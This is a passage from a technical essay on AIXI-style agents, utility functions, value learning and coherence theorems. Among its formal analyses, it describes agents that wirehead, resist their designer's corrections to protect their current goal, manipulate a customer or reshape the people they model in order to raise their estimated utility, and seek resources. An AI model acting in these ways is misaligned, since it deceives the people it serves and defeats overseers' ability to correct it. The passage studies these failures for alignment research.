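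Relying on one program also makes Hibbard's agent less cautious than Mennen's. If programs in which R lights the lamp have 2/3 of the weight, and the most probable program is one of them, Hibbard's agent treats R as certain to work, so it prefers R to L and has no reason to check. Hibbard accepts that errors in the model lead to errors in the utility, but points out that a wrong model can do worse damage than wireheading. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

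### Altering the measure itself

A reader of Heinisch's post objected that none of these formulas can help, because a physical machine has to compute its goal measure somewhere, whether one calls the result a reward or a utility. The reader argued that if the machine can change that computation and understands what would follow, it will set the result to the maximum. On this view, humans are safe only because their reward circuits are hard to reach inside the skull and because they have never experienced what they are missing.

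The usual reply is that the agent must judge such a change before making it, using the utility function it has now. Suppose action W rewrites the function so that every history scores 1, and leaves the lamp dark. The current function depends on the lamp, so W is worth 0 and L is worth 0.7, and the agent chooses L. The objection assumes that the agent wants a high output from whatever function it has later, which is a different goal.

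Heinisch defined three agents that differ in which utility function they use to judge the future. Agent 1 judges the whole future by its present function. Agent 2 judges each cycle by the function it will have in that cycle, and Agent 3 judges everything by the function it will have at the end. She tested them on the Simpleton Gambit, a bargain Orseau and Ring devised in which the agent gets maximal utility in every later cycle but becomes a simpleton that always takes the same default action.

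Suppose the agent normally earns 0.7 per cycle. If it accepts the bargain, it loses the current cycle's 0.7, and the altered function then gives 1 in every later cycle. The present function assigns a value of 0 to life as a simpleton.

- Agent 1 refuses, because accepting would lose it 0.7 in every cycle.
- Agent 2 gains 0.3 in each later cycle. With two cycles left this comes to 0.6 and it refuses, but with three it comes to 0.9 and it accepts.
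- Agent 3 accepts, because the final function gives the highest possible score.

Heinisch nevertheless had doubts about Agent 1, because it plans for opportunities that it will not take once its function has changed. In an example from the discussion of her post, an agent chooses A or B twice, with utilities of 10 for AA, −1 for AB, 0 for BA and 1 for BB. Between the two choices, someone swaps the utilities of AA and AB. Agent 1 starts with A, expecting to reach AA. Its altered function then leads it to choose B, so it ends up with AB, which its original function ranked last.

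The same discussion produced a fourth agent, which judges outcomes by its present function but uses its future function to predict what it will do. It sees that A would lead to AB, so it starts with B and ends with BB, worth 1. It also refuses the Simpleton Gambit.

*Model-based Utility Functions* proves that an agent never switches policies if it switches only for a strict improvement. At each step, the agent chooses both an action and the policy it will follow afterwards. A new policy would have to score higher by the agent's present utility function, but the present policy already picks whatever scores highest. The proof assumes a constant discount rate and an environment that cannot read or write the agent's program. A physical machine may not meet the second assumption, since a fault or another agent could change its program. AIXI meets it because its calculation takes place outside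 its environment.

The proof applies to any utility function, including bad ones. An agent that values only what its camera shows will refuse to give up that goal and will keep shining the bulb into the camera.

### Learning the utility function

An agent that protects its current utility function may also resist its designer's corrections. Hibbard points out that this matters even for his own proposal, in which the agent's utility depends on its model and so should become more accurate as the model improves. An agent that maximises its current, inaccurate utility might decide to prevent those improvements.

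Dewey proposed value learners, which treat the right utility function as something to find out. The agent has several candidate functions $u_i$ and a rule that gives each a probability in the light of a history. It chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_h P(h\mid h_{k-1}a_k)\sum_i P(u_i\mid h)\,u_i(h),$$

where $h$ runs over complete histories and $P(h\mid h_{k-1}a_k)$ assumes that the agent also acts well later. The agent judges each possible future by what it would then believe about its goal, so it has a reason to learn.

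*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace. Suppose the two destinations are equally likely to be right, deliveries to the home always succeed, and deliveries to the workplace succeed 60% of the time. Flying straight to the home is worth 0.5. Calling the customer first and following the answer is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

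Suppose the drone can talk the customer into saying "home". If its rule takes every answer at face value, persuasion is worth 1, and the drone has the same kind of incentive as it had with Bob's button. If the rule treats an answer obtained by persuasion as no evidence, the probabilities stay at one half and persuasion is worth 0.5. The rule must therefore work like a belief about a fact that the drone's actions cannot change. More precisely, no plan may alter the average probability the drone expects to give each candidate function.

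Hibbard faces the same problem when he bases utility on human values. His agent learns a model of many people, asks each modelled person to rate a possible future between 0 and 1, and averages the ratings. If the people in that future do the rating, the agent can raise its utility by altering them so that they approve of everything. Hibbard instead has the agent use models of people as they are at an earlier time. This removes the incentive to change people's judgment, but it lets earlier values govern later lives, which was Pitis's worry about consistent preferences. Hibbard's book also discusses ways to update this reference point as humanity changes.

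He proposes two stages, so that the model is accurate before anything acts on it. The first system only observes and learns from the actions of many separate assistants, each talking to one person. A second system then acts, using the model and the values derived from it.

### What counts as an outcome

The VNM theorem applies to each of these goals, whether the outcomes are percept sequences, histories of actions and percepts, or programs together with actions. An agent can satisfy all four axioms whether it prefers R because it wants to see light or prefers L because it wants the lamp lit.

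*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies agents by what they assign utility to, such as states of the environment, their own internal states or their observations. Many toy agents fit more than one class because each state of their environment produces a different observation. In the light example, if seeing light always means that the light is on, it makes no difference whether the designer assigns utility to the light or to seeing it, until the agent gains an action like R.

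Coherent preferences thus imply that the agent's goal is to maximize expected utility, but they don't determine what the utility is defined over. A designer who wants the lamp lit has to define utility over outcomes that distinguish a lit lamp from a lit camera, and then find a way for the agent to tell which it is likely to get.

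## A utility function that justifies any behaviour

A utility function over histories can score the agent's own actions, so an agent's only goal might be to act in a certain way, however pointless. For any deterministic policy, one can define a utility function that makes AIXI follow that policy and no other.

### A penalty for every departure

Let $\pi$ be the policy, and let $\pi(h_{t-1})$ be the action that it prescribes after $t-1$ cycles. Start with a utility of 1 and subtract $2^{-t}$ for each cycle $t$ in which the agent does something else:

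$$u_\pi(h)=1-\sum_{t\,:\,a_t\neq\pi(h_{t-1})}2^{-t}.$$

If the history breaks off, only the cycles recorded in it count.

In the light example, suppose $\pi$ presses the switch first and then presses again only if it saw dark. A wrong action lowers the utility by 1/2 in the first cycle and by 1/4 in the second. The sixteen complete histories therefore have utilities of 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, with four histories at each value. An agent that follows $\pi$ gets a utility of 1 whether the switch works or the wires are crossed.

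The penalties add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the utility always lies between 0 and 1. It is also continuous, because two histories that agree for $n$ cycles have the same penalties up to then, and later penalties total at most $2^{-n}$. The function therefore meets every condition that utility-based AIXI imposes.

An agent that follows $\pi$ never incurs a penalty, so it gets a utility of 1 in every history it can reach. No policy can do better, whatever the agent believes, so $\pi$ is optimal.

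AIXI's belief matters only for showing that no other behaviour is equally good. Suppose that another policy can reach the history $h_{t-1}$ and then takes an action other than $\pi(h_{t-1})$. For any finite sequence of percepts, some program in ξ produces it, so this history and any next percept $e_t$ have positive probability. The departure lowers expected utility by at least

$$2^{-t}\,\xi(e_1\ldots e_t\,\|\,a_1\ldots a_t)>0.$$

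This number may be tiny, but an agent that maximises expected utility responds to any difference. Every best policy therefore acts like $\pi$ in every history it can reach.

A simpler function would give 1 to histories without departures from $\pi$ and 0 to all others. That works for a finite lifetime, but over an infinite lifetime it is discontinuous, like the goal of never seeing dark. It would also leave the agent indifferent to everything after its first mistake. With the penalties above, an agent that has made a mistake still does best to follow $\pi$ from then on.

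Giving the agent a bonus of $2^{-t}$ for each correct action, instead of a penalty for each wrong one, is equivalent for endless histories but not if the agent can die, because a dead agent loses its future bonuses but incurs no future penalties. Suppose $\pi$ always presses the switch, and the agent believes that pressing in the first cycle has a 90% chance of ending the interaction before any percept arrives, and that everything else is safe. Leaving the switch alone in the first cycle and pressing it forever afterwards is worth 1/2 under either scheme. Following $\pi$ is worth 1 with penalties but only 0.1 with bonuses, so with bonuses the agent leaves the switch alone in the first cycle.

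If missing probability is read as ignorance, the penalties behave like bonuses, because the worst continuation of a broken-off history is one in which the agent departs from $\pi$ in every later cycle. So when some probability is missing, the proof works only if the missing probability is read as death, or if the worst case is taken over percepts alone while the agent keeps following $\pi$.

### Additive goals can be pointless too

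Suppose that the policy is a fixed sequence of actions $b_1,b_2,\ldots$, which the agent should carry out regardless of what it sees. The penalty in each cycle then depends only on the current action and the time. For an endless history, the utility is

$$u_b(h)=\sum_t 2^{-t}\,r_t(a_t),\qquad r_t(a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }a=b_t\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This utility function is a sum of separate values for each cycle, so it passes Fishburn's test of additive independence for actions and percepts taken together. If the required action is always "press", $r_t$ is the same function in every cycle. The weights are geometric, so the agent's plans are time-consistent. It differs from Hutter's sum only in that the value depends on the action instead of the percept.

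Additivity excludes the penalty function for the policy that presses again only after dark, because the second-cycle penalty depends on the first percept, but an additive utility function can still lead to that policy. Suppose the agent in the light example gets 1 for light in the first cycle and 1 for dark in the second. It presses the switch in the first cycle. If it sees light, the switch works, so it leaves the switch alone in the second. If it sees dark, the wires are crossed, so it presses again. Additivity also allows an agent whose only aim is to press a switch forever. To exclude that aim, the utility function must score only percepts, not actions. If the switch is disconnected, pressing it and leaving it alone give the same percepts, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

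There are two loopholes. If every percept sequence has the same utility, all policies are equally good, so always pressing the switch is still optimal. And if a camera shows the agent's finger on the switch, a utility function over percepts can indirectly assign utility to pressing it.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* removes actions from the utility function more thoroughly, by considering a deterministic environment where only the state at a final time has value. It still needs a separate treatment of the case where every final state has the same value.

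### Whether maximising utility predicts anything

If every policy maximises some utility function, we learn nothing about an agent's behaviour from being told that it maximises expected utility. Even a rock maximises a utility function that gives 1 for doing exactly what the rock did and 0 for anything else. The forum post *Consequentialists* gives this problem as the main reason people have had a low opinion of the VNM theorem.

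The objection matters for some arguments about AI risk. They claim that a very capable system will not make choices that others can exploit, so it will look like an expected utility maximiser. They conclude that it will pursue goals in the world, gather resources and protect itself. But a robot that only twitches is also a maximiser, with $u_\pi$ as its utility function, and it has no use for resources. The arguments therefore need another premise, for example that developers will train systems to bring about particular outcomes.

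Arguments from exploitation have the same difficulty. A traveller who flies from London to Paris, then to Rome and back to London has paid three fares to end up where she started. The airlines have exploited her if she cares only about her final location and her money, but not if she values the whole trip.

### What the axioms do rule out

The VNM axioms restrict choices once the same outcomes appear in different lotteries. Suppose an agent ranks 11 above 10 and 10 above 00. It chooses a certain 10 over a lottery with an 80% chance of 11 and a 20% chance of 00. It also chooses a 20% chance of 11 over a 25% chance of 10, with 00 otherwise in both cases. With $u(11)=1$ and $u(00)=0$, the first choice requires $u(10)>0.8$. The second requires $0.25\,u(10)<0.2$, so $u(10)<0.8$. No utility function over the four sequences fits both choices. The economist Maurice Allais pointed out in the 1950s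 that many people choose this way when the prizes are money.

The contradiction disappears if the history records which choice the agent faced. Seeing 10 after turning down the first gamble is then a different outcome from seeing 10 in the second lottery, and the two can have different utilities. Letting the value of money vary freely from moment to moment likewise removes contradictions between choices that people make at different times.

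In AIXI's setting, different plans can still lead to the same history, so the axioms rule out some preferences even when histories include actions. Suppose the agent has pressed the switch in the first cycle but has not yet seen the result. It has four plans for the second cycle, because it can press the switch or leave it alone after light, and likewise after dark. There are 24 ways to rank four plans without ties. But a plan's expected utility is the sum of one number for its response to light and another for its response to dark, so the better response to one result can't depend on the planned response to the other. This leaves only eight possible rankings.

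Each of the four plans is still first in two of the eight rankings, so the axioms constrain how the agent compares its plans but not which one it ranks first. An observer who only watches the agent act sees only its top choice. Testing the axioms therefore requires offering the agent choices between the other plans as well.

Economists can use a theorem of Sydney Afriat to test whether a consumer's purchases at various prices fit any sensible utility function. No such function fits a shopper who buys basket A when B is cheaper and B when A is cheaper. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses Afriat's theorem and similar results for beliefs and for choices under uncertainty to construct penalties for training language models. Each penalty is zero exactly when some coherent set of beliefs or preferences can explain the model's answers. The paper recommends these penalties only as a complement to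 other training signals, because coherence does not restrict which objective explains the behaviour.

### Translating preferences into actions

One can also accept that the framework predicts nothing by itself and still find it useful. Newton's second law predicts nothing by itself either, since some force will account for any motion. It yields predictions only when combined with a claim about the forces, such as the law of gravity. Similarly, AIXI's formula turns claims about an agent's utility function into claims about its actions.

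In the light example, the agent gives the working switch a probability of 2/3 and the crossed wires 1/3. Suppose its utility depends only on percepts. After the first cycle it knows which program is right and can choose its second percept. It therefore strictly prefers to press first exactly when

$$\max\{u(11),u(10)\}>\max\{u(01),u(00)\}.$$

If we know that 11 is the agent's favourite sequence, we can predict that it will press. Seeing it press also lets us infer that no sequence starting with dark is its favourite. Both inferences assume that utility depends only on percepts. The penalty function does not meet that assumption, so it does not contradict them.

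This seems a good defence of the formalism, but it means giving up the claim that we can predict an agent's behaviour from coherence alone, since all the predictions depend on the restriction that someone adds.

### Preferring simple utility functions

*Consequentialists* proposes giving simpler utility functions more weight and calling something an agent to the extent that a simple utility function predicts its behaviour. It defends this preference for simplicity by comparing it with Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which also needs a reasonable universal machine. A sufficiently strange machine can make that theory predict nearly anything, but people still use it because an absurd machine is usually easy to recognise. The post considers the utility function that justifies a rock's behaviour ugly in the same way.

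But some pointless utility functions are very short. "Press the switch in every cycle" takes one line, as does "never do anything". The post avoids this problem by using "simple" in a special sense. The behaviour must be consistent with respect to simple patterns in the world and generally useful resources. A rock fails this test because a hundred-dollar bill on top of it brings it no closer to any goal, and anyone can take the bill away. The test is reasonable, but it restricts what the utility function is about more than how long its description is.

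A reader of the post objects that even a reasonably compact function may give no information about goals. One could probably find an energy function, about as long as a language model's weights, whose minimum corresponds to the model's calculations. That function would predict the model's output, but we would learn little from it about what the characters in the text want, since it refers only to weights and activations.

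There is also a limit to how much description length can count against $u_\pi$. Suppose a program plans actions for a short utility function $u$. The planner and $u$ together describe the resulting policy $\pi$, and a few more lines turn this into a description of $u_\pi$. So the description of $u_\pi$ is longer than that of $u$ by at most roughly the length of the planner, however complicated the behaviour looks.

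AIXI with an infinite lifetime is an exception. A program for $u_\pi$ would give a program for $\pi$, because one can find the policy's next action by checking which action avoids the penalty. No program can compute AIXI's policy, so no program can compute its penalty function either, although the discounted sum of its rewards is easy to compute. A preference for short programs therefore clearly favours the reward sum for the ideal agent, but much less clearly for any computable approximation.

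### When the belief does the same work

Using rewards still leaves some of this freedom. In Hutter's version, the goal is always to maximise the sum of rewards, so nobody can add a penalty for leaving the switch alone, but somebody still has to choose the universal machine. That choice determines which programs are short and therefore how much weight each environment gets.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much depends on this choice. They assume finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and 1, and discount weights with a finite sum. They scale values so that the highest possible value is 1. They require a universal mixture only to give positive weight to every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below.

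Take any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture ξ that a program can approximate from below, and a small number $\varepsilon>0$. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure, it gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The agent's new belief is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

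This is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps some weight. (The total is less than one, but a semimeasure allows that.)

As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and ξ make the same predictions, so no percept can count against $\nu$. After rescaling, $\nu$ keeps a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and ξ keeps $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Following $\pi$ is worth what ξ says it is worth. Any departure earns nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 otherwise, so it is worth at most

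$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon.$$

If the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and the expected value under ξ of continuing to follow it is more than $\varepsilon$, the next action of $\pi$ is the only optimal one.

Leike and Hutter call $\xi'$ a dogmatic prior. Suppose the agent can pull one of two levers, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and $\pi$ always pulls the left one. If the left lever reliably gives a reward of 0.1, the agent never tries the right one, even if it would give a reward of 1 every time. Similarly, if the agent has to predict a sequence of bits and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, AIXI will also get only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

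*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version that starts from any Bayesian mixture over this class. For each environment, it adds a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ but sends the agent to hell if it deviates, and it gives the copy much more weight than the original.

The condition on expected reward matters in an endless life, because an agent with very poor prospects has little to lose by departing from the policy. Leike and Hutter can drop the condition when the lifetime is finite. After any history, some program gives a reward of 1 from then on, so the expected reward is never exactly zero. There are only finitely many histories, so one can choose $\varepsilon$ smaller than the expected reward after any of them. The policy no longer has to be computable either, since a finite table can list all its actions. So for every policy there is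 some universal mixture under which a reward-maximising AIXI follows it for its entire life.

Leike and Hutter also construct a belief under which all policies are equally good, much as they are under a constant utility function. For a lifetime of $m$ cycles with two actions, each program begins with $m$ bits that determine in which cycles the agent's actions are swapped. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the agent's choices don't affect the percepts it expects. Leike and Hutter call the machine that runs these programs unnatural because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer and depends on the agent's lifetime.

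### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality doesn't rely on any particular weights, but it can't be used to fault a dogmatic agent. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Since every environment has positive weight, a policy that did so would have a higher weighted total than AIXI, which already has the highest total possible.

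Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Suppose that some policy $\tilde\pi$ beats $\pi$ in one environment. Then there is a history after which the two policies take different actions while rewards still count. Consider an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one $\pi$ would take, and 0 forever otherwise. Here $\pi$ does better, so $\tilde\pi$ does not do at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. The argument requires only that the percepts include one with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 1, and that the class contains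 all these environments.

Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure does distinguish between policies, but its weights also depend on the choice of universal machine. With a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI with a dogmatic belief can score almost as low as possible if the weights come from a different machine.

### Ruling out dogmatic beliefs

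As with utility functions, one could insist on a simple machine. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the new machine and an ordinary reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. A dogmatic machine needs about $-\log_2\varepsilon$ extra bits to simulate the reference machine, or about 7 bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. For the reference machine to simulate the dogmatic one, the program has to contain a description of $\pi$. The requirement therefore excludes complicated dogmas, but "always pull the left lever" is short enough to pass. The requirement also leaves open which reference machine to use.

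Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its own beliefs. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every environment in the class, for any choice of universal machine. But the guarantee compares the agent only with the best it can still achieve from its current position, so an agent can satisfy it even after exploration has led it into a trap. BayesExp also has to take actions that it considers very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous.

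An agent with the penalty function and an agent with the dogmatic belief may behave identically for their whole lives, but an experimenter could tell them apart by forcing each to pull the right lever once. If the lever gives a reward of 1, the dogmatic agent has seen something that $\nu$ ruled out. It discards $\nu$, acts on ξ from then on, and may well keep pulling the right lever. The other agent goes back to the left lever, because the reward was never part of its goal.

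## How limits on the utility function limit the choice of action

If the utility function can be anything, any action can be the best one. Limits on the function rule out some actions, and in small cases one can work out exactly which ones each limit excludes.

Suppose an agent acts once and then sees light or dark. It knows that the probability of light is 0.2 after action A, 0.5 after B and 0.8 after C.

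If utility may depend on the action, any of the three actions can be the single best one. For example, the utility function can assign 1 to that action and 0 to the other two, whatever the agent sees.

If utility depends only on the percept, an action that gives light with probability $p$ has an expected utility of

$$p\,u(1)+(1-p)\,u(0)=u(0)+p\,[u(1)-u(0)].$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so its highest point is at one end unless the line is flat. An agent that prefers light takes C, one that prefers dark takes A, and one that does not care has no reason to prefer any of the three actions, so B is never the only best action.

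Action B gives light with probability 0.5, and so does tossing a coin to decide between A and C. By the independence axiom, an agent that values only percepts cannot prefer this mixture to both A and C, so it cannot prefer B to both either. Coherence therefore excludes choosing B in order to keep the chance of light at exactly one half, but only because the utility function leaves out the action.

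If we also assume that the agent prefers light to dark, only C is left. We can then predict its choice without knowing how strong its preference is.

### When an action can be the only best one

The same reasoning works for any finite number of percepts. Let $p_a$ be the list of probabilities that action $a$ gives to the percepts, and let $u$ be the list of their utilities, so that the expected utility is the dot product $u\cdot p_a$. The convex hull of a set of these probability lists contains all their weighted averages, which are the distributions the agent could produce by choosing among the corresponding actions at random.

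For a single decision with finitely many actions, some utility function over percepts makes a given action the unique best choice if and only if that action's distribution over percepts lies outside the convex hull of the other actions' distributions.

Half of this is easy to see. If $p_a$ is a weighted average of the other distributions, its expected utility is the same weighted average of their expected utilities, so it cannot be larger than all of them.

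For the other half, suppose that $p_a$ lies outside the hull. Let $q$ be the point of the hull nearest to $p_a$, and choose the utilities $u=p_a-q$. Every point $c$ in the hull then satisfies $u\cdot c\le u\cdot q$, because otherwise a small step from $q$ towards $c$ would lead to a point in the hull even nearer to $p_a$. Therefore

$$u\cdot c\;\le\;u\cdot q\;=\;u\cdot p_a-|u|^2\;<\;u\cdot p_a,$$

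and action $a$ is better than all the others. Geometrically, the points with the same expected utility as $q$ form a hyperplane that separates $p_a$ from the interior of the hull.

For example, suppose that B gives dark with probability 0.4, dim light with 0.2 and bright light with 0.4, while A and C never give dim light. No mixture of A and C now matches B. The nearest one gives dark and bright light with probability 0.5 each, so the construction assigns utilities of −0.1 to dark, 0.2 to dim and −0.1 to bright. B then has an expected utility of −0.04, while A and C both have −0.1.

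These utilities rank dim light above bright light. If the agent must like bright light best and dark least, B is excluded again, because C gives a higher chance of bright light and a higher chance of light that is at least dim.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar test to policies in Markov environments, where the reward depends on the state. If an agent can settle in either of two states or alternate between them forever, alternating is never its only best policy, because the time it spends in each state is then a weighted average of the times it would spend there by settling in one state or the other.

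The same proof works for AIXI with a finite lifetime if policies replace actions and whole percept sequences replace percepts. If the agent lives forever, a policy inside the hull of the others still cannot be the only best one. But the agent then has infinitely many other policies, and their hull may come arbitrarily close to a policy outside it, so the nearest-point argument no longer works.

### Two plans with the same chance of light

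Suppose the agent lives for two cycles and chooses between two lamps. Plan X uses a lamp that is equally likely to be on in both cycles or off in both, so it gives 11 or 00. Plan Y uses a lamp that is on in exactly one cycle, equally likely to be the first or the second, so it gives 10 or 01.

These are the two lotteries from Fishburn's additivity test, so every agent that maximises a sum of rewards is indifferent between them. An agent that wants to see light exactly once chooses Y, because Y always achieves this and X never does.

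A third agent cares only about the number of lights, and its utility $g$ is concave, so the second light adds no more utility than the first. X is worth the average of $g(0)$ and $g(2)$, and Y is worth $g(1)$. If $g$ is the square root of the number of lights, X is worth about 0.71 and Y is worth 1. The agent takes Y whenever the second light adds strictly less utility than the first.

The utility function can be concave even if the agent dislikes light. If no lights are worth 0, one is worth −1 and two are worth −3, the agent still prefers Y, which has an expected utility of −1, to X, which has −1.5. Concavity therefore determines the choice between X and Y but not whether the agent would turn on a lamp.

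In the light example, we can also count how many of the eight deterministic policies each limit leaves, again with probability 2/3 for the working switch.

| Limit on the utility function | Policies that can be the only best one |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Depends only on percepts | 8 |
| Also adds a separate value for each cycle | 4 |
| Also uses one reward function, with positive weights | 2 |
| Also gives light the higher reward | 1 |

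The agent learns from the first percept which program is right, so a utility function over percepts determines which second percept it prefers after light, which it prefers after dark, and which first percept it prefers. These three preferences can vary independently, giving eight combinations. If utility is additive, the agent prefers the same second percept after light and after dark. If a single reward function applies to both steps, it also prefers that same percept at the first step.

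Removing the agent's actions from the utility function ruled out B above, but it rules out none of the eight policies here, because none of them produces a weighted average of what the other seven produce.

A limit on the utility function can also rule out some rankings of policies while still allowing any policy to rank first. In the light example, the agent that uses the square root and an agent with a reward of 1 per light follow the same policy, but only the agent that uses the square root prefers Y to X. Subramani and colleagues look at complete rankings because an agent in training may never reach the best policy.

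### Goals that end early

Some utility functions depend only on the first $n$ cycles. Two policies that lead to the same probabilities for what happens in those cycles are then equally good, however much they differ later, so the agent never gives up expected utility from the first $n$ cycles for later gains.

Suppose an agent can use a lamp immediately and get two cycles of light before it fails for good, or leave it off for two cycles to charge a battery and get light for the next 98. If each cycle of light up to cycle $n$ is worth 1, then when $n=2$, using the lamp immediately is worth 2 and charging is worth nothing. The options are equal when $n=4$, and the agent charges the battery only if $n$ is at least 5.

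For a continuous utility function, the result is approximate. If nothing after cycle $H$ can change the utility by more than $\varepsilon$, the agent will sacrifice at most $\varepsilon$ of expected utility in the first $H$ cycles for the sake of later ones. Here, each possible sequence of the first $H$ cycles is scored by the utility of its worst continuation. If one policy's expected score is more than $\varepsilon$ below another's, later cycles cannot make up the difference.

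This limit weakens one argument that capable agents will gather resources, since an agent has no reason to give up utility for resources that it can use only after its goal has ended. It may still gather resources to use before then. It also has no reason to give up utility to prevent damage after cycle $n$, so a goal that ends early is not necessarily safe.

### Inferring utilities from choices

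An observer can run the calculation backwards. If the observer knows the agent's belief and sees it choose plan $a$ over plan $b$, the utilities must satisfy

$$\sum_h\big[P_a(h)-P_b(h)\big]\,u(h)\ge 0,$$

where $P_a(h)$ is the probability of $h$ under plan $a$. This is a linear inequality in the utilities, and each further choice adds another.

An agent cares only about the number of lights, and its utility function $g$ has $g(0)=0$ and $g(1)=1$. It turns down plan X, whose expected utility is $0.5\,g(2)$, for a plan that gives one light with probability 0.9 and none otherwise, so $g(2)$ is at most 1.8. Later it prefers X to a plan that gives one light with probability 0.6, so $g(2)$ is at least 1.2. These choices rule out a reward of 1 for each light, which would make $g(2)=2$, and the goal of seeing light exactly once, which would make $g(2)=0$. They allow $g(n)=\sqrt{n}$, which gives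 $g(2)\approx1.41$.

The observer cannot rule out a constant utility function from any number of such choices, and so must exclude it with a separate assumption, which here is $g(1)=1$.

An observer usually sees only AIXI's actions, not its plans. A first press in the light example therefore does not give a single linear inequality, because the observer does not know whether the agent was aiming for 11 or 10.

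If the observer doesn't know the belief either, a choice restricts belief and utility jointly. Suppose the agent gives probability $p$ to a working switch and $1-p$ to crossed wires. For one cycle, the advantage of pressing over leaving the switch alone is

$$(2p-1)\,\big[u(1)-u(0)\big].$$

A press therefore has two explanations. Either the agent likes light and thinks that the switch probably works, or it likes dark and thinks that the wires are probably crossed. (It could also be indifferent.)

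A second press can tell these apart. If the first press gave light, the agent now knows the switch works, so pressing again suggests it likes light. Its first press then suggests that $p$ was at least one half. This inference assumes the agent values percepts the same way in both cycles. An agent that wanted dark first and light second could also press twice if it had expected crossed wires.

### Rewards that an experiment could measure

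An agent may care about something it doesn't see, such as a lamp in a closed box. Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* proposes a class of goals that includes such cases but excludes many arbitrary goals. It starts from the environment's "instrumental state", the probabilities of all future observations for every way the agent might act. Two situations that the agent could never tell apart, whatever it did, are the same instrumental state, even if a programmer has labeled them differently.

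An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each of these states. It must be continuous, so observations further in the future eventually make less and less difference to it. It must also be affine, meaning the value of a mixture of two states is the average of their values, weighted as in the mixture. Kosoy derives the second condition from the VNM theorem, because no experiment can distinguish a mixture of two states from a lottery over them.

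Suppose the three actions from the beginning of this section affect whether a lamp is lit in a box, which the agent could open but never does. All three give the same percepts, so a utility function over percepts cannot rank them. An instrumental reward of 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for an unlit one makes C the best action. The value of B is still halfway between the values of A and C, because the function is affine, so B can never be the only best action.

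Kosoy proves that every instrumental reward function corresponds to an experiment, and vice versa. An experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually, together with a bounded score for each result. The reward of a state is the experiment's average score when it begins in that state.

Measuring the reward may destroy the thing being rewarded. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent shapes scrap metal into paperclips inside a box with a shuttered window. Opening the shutter lets the agent see the metal but also makes the machinery move chaotically and ruin the metal's shape. The agent therefore has to work with the shutter closed most of the time, without seeing the result.

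Because the reward depends only on how the environment would behave from now on, the agent cannot value pressing a disconnected switch if the press changes nothing. Kosoy notes that if the reward may also depend on the history, one can again make any policy optimal for any initial belief. But restricting the reward to future behaviour does not exclude every pointless goal. If the environment keeps a log of the agent's actions that the agent could read, an experiment can reveal whether the log contains only presses. An instrumental reward function could then favour pressing the switch forever.

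The definition fits AIXI's setting fairly well. An instrumental state can be any environment whose probabilities sum to one, including one that depends on the whole history. AIXI's belief after each history is a mixture of environments, so it also has a value if its probabilities have been made to sum to one.

Kosoy's learning guarantee does not apply to AIXI. It limits how much an agent loses by not knowing its environment from the start, but only in finite Markov environments without irreversible mistakes, and AIXI's mixture contains many environments where a single mistake is permanent. In Kosoy's setting, the agent sees the state but may not know what the state is worth. For example, a robot may have to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. The guarantee also requires that the agent's experiments to find this out end within a bounded time on average.

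Death is also a problem because the theory assumes that observations continue forever. One could add a special observation that always follows death, but all deaths would then have the same value. A robot bodyguard would have no reason to prefer a death that saves its client to one that does not.

### Short utility functions

Another possible limit is to allow only utility functions with short descriptions. For a fixed belief, almost no policy can then be the single best policy. Programs of at most 100 bits describe fewer than $2^{101}$ utility functions, and each utility function has at most one policy that is better than all others. With two actions and two percepts, an agent that lives for ten cycles has $2^{1023}$ deterministic policies, so fewer than one in $2^{922}$ can be the single best policy.

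The limit is useful even to an observer who sees only one life of the agent. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 choices between two actions. For a fixed belief and fixed percepts, each utility function with a single best policy predicts one sequence of actions. Utility functions within the limit can predict fewer than $2^{101}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible sequences, so actions chosen by coin toss would match one of these predictions with a probability below $2^{-899}$. A match is therefore evidence that the agent's behaviour is regular rather than random. It doesn't show that the behaviour is purposeful, because "always press" passes the test as easily as "get as much light as possible".

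The count requires only a fixed belief, so it also applies to AIXI. Which policies remain depends on the programming language and the belief, so the count does not identify them.

Kosoy suggests a narrower use of simplicity. If a designer has defined a reward only for the states of one particular model of the world and needs to extend it to all instrumental states, the designer could choose the extension whose experiment and scoring rule have the shortest program. Kosoy leaves the details to future research.

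### Keeping options open

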